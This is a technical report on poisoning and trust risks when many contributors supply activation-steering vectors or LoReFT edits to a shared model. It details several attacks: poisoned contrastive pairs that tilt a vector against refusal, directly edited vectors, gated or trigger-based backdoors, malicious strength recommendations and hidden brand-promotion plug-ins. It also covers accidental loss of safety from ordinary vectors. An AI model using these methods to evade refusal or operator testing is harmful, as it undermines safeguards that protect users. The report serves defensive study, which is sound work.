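# Poisoning and trust risks when many people contribute steering interventions to one model

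## How steering interventions work and how many people come to share one model

A steering intervention changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. To make a model answer in bullet points, in Spanish, or with less flattery, someone finds a pattern in the activations that goes with that behaviour and adds more of it while the model runs. Researchers call the technique activation steering or representation engineering, and hobbyists who run models on their own computers usually call the pattern a control vector. Making one takes little data and no retraining, and the result is a small file that anyone with the same model can use.

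Steering interventions are easy to share because they are small, portable files, but sharing them requires trust. A contributor supplies an intervention, or the example texts behind one, and an operator (whoever runs the model) decides whether to apply it. A bad contribution, whether malicious or mistaken, can change the model's behaviour for people who have never heard of the contributor. How far the damage spreads depends on the intervention's arithmetic and on how people share it.

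### Activations and the steering vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many steering experiments use, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each layer uses the activations from the layer before it, and after the last layer the model uses the final token's activation to predict the next token. An edit to an activation halfway up the stack therefore affects what later layers compute and can change the prediction.

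One can treat an activation as a point in space, with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and a behaviour as a direction in that space. The usual way to find the direction is to subtract one average from another. Take N contrastive pairs: in each, one text $x_i^+$ shows the behaviour and the other, $x_i^-$, does not. Run all the texts through the model, record the activation $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$, and compute

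$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(x_i^-).$$

The result $v$ is the steering vector. To use it, the operator replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where the strength $\alpha$ is a single number. A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The details of steering vary from team to team. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) computed each vector from only 20 pairs of texts, using the activation at the last token of each text. In their main experiments, they added the vector only while the model read the prompt. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions instead. The two texts in each pair are identical except for the answer letter at the end, and they took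 the activation at that letter to keep the rest of the prompt from affecting the difference between the two activations.

Suppose a toy model's activations each contain two numbers. Two texts with bullet points give the activations (5, 1) and (3, 3), whose mean is (4, 2). The same texts written as plain paragraphs give (1, 2) and (1, 4), whose mean is (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). At strength 2, the operator adds (6, −2) to every activation, so (2, 5) becomes (8, 3) and (8, 5) becomes (14, 3).

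Perhaps only the first number is related to bullet points, and the −1 comes from some other feature of these particular texts. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two piles, wanted or unwanted. It also gives each text a fixed weight, so if one text's activation changes by some amount, the vector changes by 1/N of that amount.

### Interventions that depend on the input

A steering vector adds the same thing whatever the user has typed. A subspace intervention can do more. The best-known version, Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT or LoReFT, comes from *ReFT* (2024), and its formula is

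$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, a list of $d$ numbers. $R$ is a matrix whose $r$ rows are directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and $r is normally far smaller than $d$. The product $Rh$ gives the activation's current position along those $r$ directions. $W$ is a second matrix of the same shape, $b$ is a list of $r$ numbers, and $Wh + b$ is the target position along the same directions. The bracketed term is the target position minus the current one, and $R^{\top}$, the transpose of $R$, converts that difference into a change to the full activation. The edit moves the activation to $Wh + b$ along the chosen directions and leaves it unchanged in every direction at right angles to them.

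The contributor trains $R$, $W$ and $b$ on examples of the desired output, rather than computing them by subtracting averages, and keeps the language model frozen. The contributor also chooses which layers and token positions to edit. In *ReFT*, the edits apply to a set number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt. The method trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, the standard technique for making small add-ons to a model's weights.

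In the toy model, let $r$ be 1, with R = (0, 1), W = (0.5, 0) and b = 1. For the activation (2, 5), the current position along R is 5 and the target is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the intervention adds (0, −3). For (8, 5), the target is 0.5 × 8 + 1 = 5, which matches the current position, so the intervention adds nothing. The bullet-point vector added (6, −2) to both. A fixed vector is the special case where W equals R, because the formula then reduces to $h + R^{\top}b$, which makes the same addition for every input.

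An intervention that barely changes most activations but changes a few by a large amount can look harmless on the prompts a tester happens to try. It could therefore contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. A backdoor is harder to hide in a fixed vector, which makes the same addition every time, although that addition can still have very different effects on a cooking question and a request to build a weapon.

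### The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal in the models they studied, and that removing this direction removes the refusals. To find a refusal direction, Li and colleagues average the final-token activations over a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. They repeat this across layers and prompt sets to get several candidates, then keep the one that best controls refusal on a separate validation set. Adding this direction makes a model refuse more, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Aidakhmetov and colleagues use 128 prompts of each kind and reverse the sign, so an attacker would add their "anti-refusal" direction to make the model refuse less.

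Two other groups have since argued that refusal involves several directions, so Li and colleagues treat the single direction as a workable approximation. A defence that protects one direction relies on the same approximation.

To say how much a steering vector interferes with refusal, researchers measure the angle between the two directions by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

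The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the refusal direction in the toy model is (0, 1). Its cosine with the bullet-point vector (3, −1) is −1/√10, or about −0.32, so the stray −1 reduces refusal. At strength 2, the vector moves an activation of (2, 5) to (8, 3), which lowers the component along refusal from 5 to 3, even though the operator only wanted bullet points. Cosine ignores length, so the strength matters too. A vector tilted slightly against refusal can remove as much of it at high strength as a more tilted vector does at low strength. The tilt may be an accident of the examples, or someone may have poisoned them to create it.

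### Five arrangements for sharing

The way the vector gets into the model determines how many people that tilt affects. The table shows the arithmetic for steering vectors with K contributions.

| Arrangement | What the operator adds to the activations | Who feels a bad contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Author only | $\alpha v$, in the author's own sessions | The author |
| Public catalogue | $\alpha v$, as downloaded | Everyone who applies the download, and anyone they serve |
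| Sum | $\alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_K v_K$ | Every user of the model, at the full strength of that contribution |
| Average | $\frac{\alpha}{K}(v_1 + \dots + v_K)$ | Every user, at 1/K of the strength |
| Pooled examples | $\alpha v$, with $v$ computed from everyone's pairs | Every user, in proportion to the examples supplied |

Author-only steering exists, mostly for research. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users at once, does not offer it by default. Ko and Chen (2026) point out in *vLLM Hook v0* that vLLM gives no access to activations without a plug-in, and they wrote one. Another plug-in, *vLLM-lens*, developed by Alan Cooney and published by the UK government's AI institute, lets a user send a steering vector along with a single request. vLLM processes tokens from many users' requests in one pass through the model, so the plug-in has to track which tokens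 belong to which request and apply each vector only to its own tokens. Keeping one user's intervention out of another user's answer therefore depends on this tracking code. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research facility described in NDIF's *The Fabric*, works on a similar principle at larger scale, with many scientists running their own edits on the same preloaded models.

Public catalogues also exist, and hobbyists started them early. llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, can load control vectors and includes a tool for making them, *cvector-generator*. People post the resulting files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. A typical entry is *Kimi K2.6 control vectors*, a set by the user gghfez for a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of its vectors runs from optimism to nihilism and another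 from humility to narcissism. The set had 454 downloads in a month, and its page points readers to more than 70 other creative-writing vectors by the user whose method gghfez follows. The page also presents as a selling point that these vectors, made for adjusting the tone of stories, can change the colours a model picks when it writes code for user interfaces. This shows that an edit can have effects far outside what its label describes.

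Hosted steering services have been less stable. The interpretability company Goodfire launched a paid interface for steering two Llama models, but has since deprecated both the interface and its demo, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Aidakhmetov and colleagues still list the interface in their 2026 appendix surveying existing sharing. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model internals, is still running and has a searchable catalogue of more than 50 million features and vectors. Signed-in users can upload their own vectors with a model, a layer and a default strength attached, then send others a link to a steered conversation, according to Neuronpedia's *Steering*.

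None of these services steers a model for the general public by default. Anthropic briefly came close in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot with one internal feature turned up so far that it kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge or speaking as if it were the bridge. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) recounts the episode and reproduces the effect on an open model. Anthropic made the intervention itself, so users didn't have to trust an outside contributor, but everyone who opened the demo got the same edit.

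Software that lets a user load more than one steering vector adds them together. According to Debian's documentation, users of llama.cpp's server can repeat the control-vector option, giving each vector its own scale, and can set the range of layers that the vectors act on. Each of gghfez's Kimi vectors must be loaded with a companion "debias" vector at strength 1. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), a study of letting users steer a chatbot by their preferences, added a vector for cuisine to one for age. The researchers picked that pair because the two overlapped least, and found that the effects mostly stacked, with some weakening at high strengths. In each of these cases one person chooses which vectors to combine. A model that automatically added up whatever vectors strangers submitted would go a step further.

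So far, research teams have averaged only their own steering vectors. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) averages five vectors that push a model from different words (treasury, lender, brokerage and so on) towards the same word, bank. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) averages directions from several languages, rescales the result, and applies it in another language. The average matched or beat that language's own vector in 15 of 24 model-language combinations. Averaging can therefore work well when the vectors come from people with the same aim and methods. The closest work to averaging among separate parties is *FedReFT* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2025), a research proposal that combines LoReFT interventions from simulated clients with different tasks. No public service appears to average vectors from independent contributors.

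Nor does any appear to pool their examples, although the nearest existing practice is close: downloading someone else's contrastive pairs and computing the vector oneself. Pooling and averaging are near relatives. If contributor k supplies $n_k$ pairs out of a total of N, and $v_k$ is the vector those pairs would give alone, then the pooled vector is

$$v = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, v_k.$$

Pooling examples produces an average weighted by how much data each person supplies. Someone who supplies 40 of 200 pairs has a fifth of the weight, so if the operator does not cap submissions, people can gain influence by submitting more. Pooling differs from averaging finished vectors mainly in what a contributor can send. An operator who averages finished vectors accepts any list of numbers, including one that no text would produce. An operator who pools examples computes the activations and can read the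 texts, so a contributor can only push the vector in ways that some text can achieve. This restricts attackers, but experiments are needed to show how much.

### What federated learning does, and two ways steering differs

Nobody yet runs a public model on averaged or pooled steering contributions, so most of the theory about protecting one has to come from the neighbouring field of federated learning, which trains one model on data that many parties keep to themselves. Google introduced the term in 2016. The standard example is the phone keyboard, where phones help improve next-word prediction without uploading what their owners typed.

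Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break one round into five steps. The server first selects some of the clients that are available, such as phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. Those clients download the current model and a training program. Each one trains on its own data and works out a change to the model. The server then collects the changes and combines them, and finally it applies the combined change to the shared model and starts again. In the most common scheme, federated averaging, the combined change is a weighted mean. *FISGuard* (2026), a paper on privacy leaks in federated learning, writes the weight of client k as

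$$p_k = \frac{|D_k|}{\sum_j |D_j|},$$

the client's share of all the data in that round. These are the same weights that pooled steering examples produce, so the combining step carries over almost unchanged. What surrounds it does not.

Federated clients usually estimate one common target. Phones that train a shared keyboard model, for example, would send updates scattered around a single correct value if all their data were perfectly typical. Real data varies between clients, and a large literature studies the effects, but because the target is shared, an update far from the rest is still somewhat suspect. Steering contributors may want different things. If one supplies a vector for Spanish and another supplies a vector for bullet points, the distance between the two is not evidence that either contributor is malicious. Even vectors made for the same goal can differ considerably. The five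 vectors per target word in *AutoLexSteer* had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with one another, although a single team made them all by one method.

Federated training also takes many rounds, whereas a steering vector is usually computed once. Avent and colleagues estimate that a federated model for phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds to train, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each. Honest updates in later rounds can dilute a bad one, and where clients keep a stable identity, the server can build a record of how each one behaves. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) averages 250 activation differences by default and considers more data only to see how soon the average stabilizes. With a vector computed this way, no later round can dilute a poisoned contribution. However, an operator can test a finished vector for as long as necessary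 before anyone uses it, while a federated server has to accept or reject thousands of updates during training.

### Malicious and careless contributors

A malicious contributor wants the model to do something the operator would not accept, most often to answer harmful requests, and wants the contribution to pass as ordinary. Aidakhmetov and colleagues assume that the attacker has the full weights of the target model, which is realistic because anyone can download open models like Llama and Gemma. The attacker can therefore compute the refusal direction as easily as a defender can. The attacker also writes the contrastive pairs, computes the vector and recommends a strength, but cannot change the model's weights or control the prompts that users later type. The user is assumed to be fairly careful, and recomputes the vector from the pairs to check that it matches, reads the pairs to see whether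 they look natural, and tries the vector on harmless prompts to confirm that it works as labelled. This particular attack needs access to the model's internals, which the attacker would not have with a closed model.

How much of this control the attacker keeps depends on the arrangement. In a catalogue, the attacker can set everything, including the suggested strength. In a sum, the operator may choose the strength but still adds the attacker's entire vector. With averaging, the attacker controls only one of K submissions, unless they register under several names. With pooling, the attacker can submit only text.

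A careless contributor has the same controls but no bad intent. This person knows which behaviour the vector is for but has probably never computed its cosine with the refusal direction. Some careless contributions are mistakes, such as pairs with swapped labels, which reverse the vector, or a strength tuned on a different version of the model. Others involve no mistake. Li and colleagues chose traits with no explicit tie to refusal, such as openness and hallucination, built vectors for them by a standard method, and measured how the vectors affected the model's safety.

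Federated learning researchers plan for both deliberate attacks and ordinary failures. Avent and colleagues discuss the two together, and much of the theory goes further by assuming a Byzantine contributor, who may send anything for any reason. The assumption is useful because an operator cannot infer a contributor's motive from a list of 4,096 numbers. It is also pessimistic about careless contributors, who do not study the operator's checks or adjust their submissions to pass them. A check that catches most careless contributions may therefore catch very few malicious ones.

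## How one contributed vector can hide a second effect

A contributed steering vector can do what its label promises and also make the model answer harmful requests. The obvious check is to apply the vector and ask the model some everyday questions. A vector labelled "Spanish" passes if the answers are in Spanish, but this check misses the second effect because it includes no harmful requests.

### Splitting a vector into two parts

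Let $u$ be the direction, of length one, that produces the advertised behaviour. Any steering vector $v$ splits into

$$v = (v \cdot u)\,u + w,$$

where $w$ is everything in $v$ at right angles to $u$. The first term does the advertised job. The arithmetic puts no restriction on $w$, which can point anywhere in the remaining 4,095 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions. An attacker wants it to point away from refusal.

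In the toy model, the first number is related to bullet points and the second to refusal. Suppose the model refuses whenever the second number is above 4. One contributor supplies the vector (3, 0) and another supplies (3, −2), both labelled "bullet points". The operator tries each at strength 2.

| Prompt | No steering | With (3, 0) | With (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking question | (2, 1), answers | (8, 1), answers | (8, −3), answers |
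| Request to build a weapon | (2, 7), refuses | (8, 7), refuses | (8, 3), answers |

Both vectors raise the first number from 2 to 8, so both produce the same bullet points. The second vector also subtracts 4 from the refusal number. This doesn't change the answer to the cooking question, which the model would have answered anyway, so someone who tests only cooking questions will rate the two vectors equally.

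Tests on real models also suggest that a behaviour score can miss a good deal of what is in a vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. They then added random directions at right angles to each vector and had classifiers score the trait in the model's answers. On average the scores moved by about 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally treat as negligible. Their explanation is that, for small edits, the model's scores for the next token are roughly

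$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v,$$

where $o_0$ is the unsteered output and $J$ is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some direction $v_0$, then adding $v_0$ to the vector changes nothing that anyone can observe in the output.

The added directions had a length of only one in the trait test, so the experiment does not show that they have no effect. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the addition as long as the steering vector, the next-token scores moved substantially. For formality on Llama, the addition shifted them by 64 units, compared with 119 for the steering vector. For truthfulness on Qwen, the addition shifted them more than the vector did. A part that changes the output without changing the trait score is more worrying for a defender than a part with no effect. $J$ also depends on the prompt, so a direction that hardly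 changes the output for a recipe request may change it a great deal for a harmful request.

Vectors contributed in good faith can also contain more than one component. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) studied vectors made by subtracting averages. They split these vectors into components with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few recurring directions. A vector computed from unsafe and safe answers contained components related to refusing, which the researchers could remove separately.

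Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, give more direct evidence that the harmful part of a vector can be separated from the useful part. They took vectors built in good faith for three behaviours, including power-seeking, and trained a single direction to subtract from each. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that the model answers) was 1.5% without steering, 12.5% with the original vectors and 2.3% after the subtraction, while the intended effect grew slightly on average. On Qwen2.5-14B, the intended effect fell to 88% of its original size, so the separation was less clean. Because Li and Kasneci trained the direction to achieve this outcome, their result shows that a suitable split exists, but not that a defender could find it just by inspecting the vector.

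### Poisoned examples behind an ordinary vector

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested whether an attacker could create a harmful second part of the vector through wording alone. In their setup, the user recomputes the vector from the texts, so the attacker can't insert numbers that the texts don't produce. They tested two models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four advertised attributes: answers in Spanish, in French, in lowercase, or with bold text. They ran the attack three times on each of the eight combinations of model and attribute, with 20 contrastive pairs per combination.

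The attack changed about 120 tokens across the 40 texts, or roughly 4 to 6% of the tokens open to change, and never more than five in one text. Most swaps were near-synonyms, such as "message" replacing "letter" and "concise" replacing "short". A few were stranger, such as "receipt" replacing "recipe". A language model asked to audit the poisoned texts flagged fewer than 2% of them.

Changing a word shifts that text's activation slightly in many directions. Each text counts for only a twentieth of its average, so one altered text has little effect, but the changes add up if all 40 texts shift the vector the same way. The clean vectors were almost at right angles to the anti-refusal direction, with cosines between -0.10 and 0.10. After poisoning, the cosines were between 0.22 and 0.59.

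Even at the largest of these cosines, most of the vector can still produce its advertised effect. When a vector has cosine $c$ with the anti-refusal direction, its component perpendicular to that direction has $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length, which is 81% for a cosine of 0.59 and 98% for 0.22.

The poisoned vectors had attack success rates of 0.20 to 0.55, while the clean ones stayed under 0.11 in seven of the eight combinations. The increase over the clean vector ranged from 19 to 51 percentage points. Four of the combinations show how loosely the damage followed the angle:

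| Model and attribute | Rise in cosine with the anti-refusal direction | Rise in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, lowercase | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Llama, bold text | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma, bold text | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Llama, Spanish | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The lowercase vector did the most damage, even though the bold-text vector tilted slightly further and ran at twice the strength. The cosine is therefore a useful warning sign, but it predicts poorly how many harmful requests will get through. Removing the refusal direction from the poisoned vectors undid most of the increase in that number, which is good evidence that the tilt caused it.

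On harmless prompts, the poisoned vectors still produced the advertised attribute. The share of answers with that attribute changed by at most 0.11, and for lowercase on Llama it rose from 0.83 to 0.91, so a user who compared the clean and poisoned versions might well have preferred the poisoned one. In seven of the eight combinations, the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one, so a limit on length would have caught few of them. The exception was 1.78 times as long, mainly because its clean vector was unusually short.

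The attack probably did more than make the model produce nonsense instead of refusals, because the three language models that judged each answer by majority vote were told to count looping or off-topic text as safe. All three agreed on 96% of nearly 18,000 answers. The effect also appeared when the team applied two of the vectors at lower strength throughout the model's answers, rather than only while it read the prompt. Attack success rose from 0.02 to 0.43 for Spanish on Gemma and from 0.06 to 0.40 for lowercase on Llama.

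These results suggest that accepting only example texts is a loose restriction on attackers. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also derive a bound on how far poisoning can move the vector:

$$\lVert \tilde v - v \rVert \le 2Ln\rho.$$

Here $\tilde v$ is the poisoned vector, $n$ is the largest number of edits in one text, and $\rho$ is the furthest one swap can move a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input). $L$ is the most the layer's activation can change per unit of change in the embeddings. The formula does not include the number of texts because the attacker edits all of them. A defender would need to find a value of $L$ for the model before using the formula to set a limit. The attack already worked with $n = 5$.

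The evidence comes from two models that are small by current standards, with no more than 8 billion parameters, and the attack needs full access to the weights. The team poisoned vectors only towards anti-refusal, so the results don't show how easily wording could hide other effects, such as a political slant. They also didn't test whether a vector poisoned for one model would work on another. For one of the eight combinations, lowercase on Gemma, even the clean vector produced lowercase only 14% of the time, so a user who tried it would probably have discarded it. The claim that the attack passes ordinary testing therefore depends on the other seven combinations.

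### Hiding the effect in a finished vector

If nobody asks for the example texts, an attacker can edit the vector directly. In the toy model, subtracting 2 from the second coordinate turns (3, 0) into (3, −2). Aidakhmetov and colleagues didn't test this easier method because their user would notice that the vector didn't match the texts.

*Trojan Activation Attack* (2023) injected steering vectors that made models less truthful or more toxic. A harmful vector that also has to do a useful job is harder to make, because the two effects can interfere. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026), Yan, Wang and colleagues wanted a steering plug-in that would strengthen refusal, as advertised, while secretly promoting a brand. They tried adding brand vectors to two existing methods for strengthening refusal. On their own, those methods led the model to refuse 92% and 94% of harmful requests.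 Adding a brand vector lowered the refusal rate to between 56% and 68%, a drop that anyone testing the advertised function would have noticed.

Removing refusal hardly affects whether an answer is in Spanish or lowercase, so tests for those traits miss the change. The brand vectors, by contrast, disturbed refusal, which the plug-in claimed to improve. The ordinary check is most likely to miss a hidden effect when that effect has little to do with the label.

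### Strength and layer

A vector usually comes with instructions, and following them can do harm even if nobody has tampered with the vector. Li and Kasneci applied their unmodified vectors to Llama-3.1-8B at several strengths and measured attack success on plainly worded harmful requests. Attack success rose by 0.4 percentage points at strength 0.5, by 8.0 at strength 1 and by 24.4 at strength 1.5. An operator who tested the vector only at 0.5 and then deployed it at a recommended strength of 1.5 would miss most of that increase.

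Increasing the strength of a safety-promoting vector can also make a model refuse less. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered two small Qwen3 models towards refusal. Refusal of unsafe requests peaked at strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5, reaching 90 to 95% on the larger model, then fell almost to zero at higher strengths. The paper attributes the collapse to damaged internal representations, so some of the answers that were not refusals may have been incoherent rather than useful for causing harm. Still, the same file can make a model more cautious or remove its caution, depending on the strength the contributor recommends.

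A test at the wrong layer could also miss the hidden effect. In the brand experiments on two Llama models, the effect was strongest around one layer and weaker in the layers on either side.

For each combination, Aidakhmetov and colleagues chose the strength (2, 3 or 4) that made their attack succeed most often while the poisoned vector still passed as normal on harmless prompts. But no published experiment appears to test an attack in which the vector works as described and only the recommended strength or layer is malicious. The measurements above make such an attack plausible. It would be easier to catch than a hidden direction, since an operator can ignore the recommendation and test a range of settings.

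### Edits that act only on some inputs

An attacker can also make an edit whose hidden part does nothing during the test. In the toy model, the fixed vector (3, −2) lowered the cooking question's refusal number from 1 to −3. The answer didn't change, but an operator watching the activations could have seen the shift. A LoReFT edit with R = (0, 1), W = (0, 0) and b = 1 instead always moves the refusal number to 1. It adds nothing for the cooking question at (2, 1), whose refusal number is already 1, but it adds (0, −6) for the weapon request at (2, 7), and the model answers. A second direction in the same edit could supply the bullet points.

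Real prompts don't all have the same refusal number, so a real edit of this kind would also have small effects on ordinary prompts. But as *RefusalGuard* (2026) points out, nothing in the LoReFT formula itself prevents an edit from moving activations along the directions related to refusal.

A gate makes the separation sharper. A gated edit computes

$$h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v,$$

where $g(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation. At 0 the edit does nothing, and at 1 it applies in full. Gates are a normal part of steering research. *GAPS* (2026) describes them as a way to steer only where the text calls for it, and *Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (2025) attaches one to a LoReFT-style edit to get more reliable answers. An operator therefore can't treat the presence of a gate as proof of bad intent.

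Gates also give the contributor more settings to choose. In the software for *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), a user supplies a behaviour vector, its layers and its strength. The user also supplies a second vector that detects a condition, along with the layer to check and a threshold. A final setting determines whether the program steers when the match is "smaller" or "larger" than the threshold. Changing that word, by mistake or on purpose, reverses which prompts get steered.

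After the simple sums failed, Yan and colleagues built a malicious gate, a plug-in that switches between a refusal vector and a brand vector depending on the prompt. They tested it on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six brands, including Nike, Tesla and Pepsi. Without the plug-in, the models mentioned the target brand in 4 to 60% of their answers to neutral shopping questions. The plug-in raised that range to 62 to 100%. For Mercedes on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 9% to 96%.

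The plug-in also did its stated job well. With it, the models refused 96 to 100% of harmful requests, and Mistral-7B's refusal rate rose from 16% to 100%. An operator running a safety test would therefore have had good reason to adopt it. The harm is hidden advertising rather than dangerous advice. Because a whole topic triggers the attack, an operator could notice the change by asking a few dozen shopping questions with and without the plug-in. A backdoor triggered only by a rare phrase would be much harder to find that way.

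Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, tested that narrower kind of trigger in models that handle both images and text. They built a steering vector into the model's code, with a detector that looks for a particular piece of text. The edit is exactly zero unless that text appears. When triggered, the vector steered the models towards the attacker's goal in tasks that included answering questions about images and generating pictures, and it could get around safety measures. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar attack that changes a language model's weights but stays inactive on ordinary inputs. In both cases the attacker supplies the model itself, and so has far more control than someone who contributes steering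 interventions.

Nobody appears to have tested a contributed LoReFT edit that behaves normally until a rare trigger appears and then removes refusals. Related experiments make the risk credible, but they don't show how reliably such an edit would work or how hard it would be to detect. An operator who accepts only a fixed list of numbers, and applies it with their own code, avoids the problem of gates entirely. The file format matters for this because four of the eight steering tools that Yan and colleagues examined could run code from a contributed file while loading it.

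## Careless contributions that weaken a model's safety training

Contributors can also weaken refusal without meaning to. Several teams have measured how often this happens and how bad it gets.

### Random directions and labelled features

The simplest test is to steer a model with random vectors. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added each of 1,000 random directions to the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then gave the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. The model gave no harmful answers without steering, but with a random direction added, it gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from zero to an average of 3.8%.

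The same raw strength can have different effects in different models, so the team set the strength as a fraction of the average length of an activation at the layer, using 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen. These are large strengths, but Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 1%, so an operator who only checked that the model still worked would not have noticed a problem. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent or repetitive text as safe. People reviewed 100 answers that it had marked harmful and agreed with 94 of those judgments.

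Few people would contribute a random direction on purpose, although a vector loaded into the wrong model might behave much like one. People do share features from sparse autoencoders. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, the network computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e^{\top}x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z.$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The matrix $W_e$ turns it into a much longer list of scores, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each score has its own direction, a column of $W_d$, and the network adds up the directions of the surviving scores to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. A feature is one score together with its direction. Because so few scores survive for any one token, many features respond to a single recognisable topic, and researchers can label them. Researchers steer with a feature by adding its direction to the activations.

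Korznikov and colleagues used 100 requests to test 1,000 features that Goodfire had extracted from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The average rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, the same as for random directions. Of the features, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one request and 353 to at least five. The most harmful feature, whose label was about modal verbs that express possibility, produced harmful answers to 35 requests. Others among the most harmful had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options".

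The team added the random directions at a different layer, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. When the team matched layer and strength on a single request about bomb-making, the features got the model to comply 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions did. A meaningful label didn't make a vector safer in either comparison. The "brand identity" feature also worked at the default settings of Goodfire's public interface, which has since been withdrawn. The model opened some answers with a disclaimer and then complied, so a filter that searches for apologetic wording would have counted those answers as refusals.

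These vectors are hard to screen because each one makes the model comply with only a few unrelated harmful requests. A feature that worked on one category of harm was seldom much more likely than average to work on another. Random steering made Llama comply on 13% of attempts for fraud and deception but only 0.1% for sexual content. An operator who sees a steered model refuse ten harmful requests therefore learns little about whether it will refuse the eleventh. Averaging 20 vectors with narrow effects produced one with a broad effect. On average across models, this vector raised compliance about fourfold over random steering.

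### Vectors made for useful jobs

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two steering vectors that a developer might plausibly want. The first reduces needless refusals. They paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a short refusal and a short agreement, then took the main direction that separates the refusals from the agreements in the model's activations. The second makes the model answer in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. They ran 400 questions with and without a request for JSON, then subtracted the average activations without the request from the average with it.

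Both vectors had their intended effect on Gemma-7B. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. The team then tested three models on 400 harmful requests from another test set, HarmBench. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B.

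The compliance result is less surprising than the JSON result, because a direction that separates agreeing from refusing is close to an anti-refusal direction by construction, even if its examples are harmless. The tuning also contributed, since the team applied the vector at nine layers with a strength of 1.3, which they chose to keep answer quality high and refusals of harmful questions low. A developer who tuned only on harmless prompts might have chosen a weaker setting. The JSON vector is better evidence that a contributor can weaken safety training by accident, because none of its examples concern refusal. The version of *Steering Externalities* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

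Steering also makes jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) more effective. One automated jailbreak succeeded on 77% of requests to Llama-2-7B without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the compliance vector. The JSON vector raised the success rates of two other jailbreaks by 4 and 6 percentage points, but Xiong and colleagues ran those tests on only 50 requests, so the increases amount to two and three extra answers.

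Li and colleagues tested a wider range of models and traits, applying their multiple-choice vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. On plainly worded requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. When they put the requests in simple jailbreak templates, such as one that forbids apologies and disclaimers, some vectors raised the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

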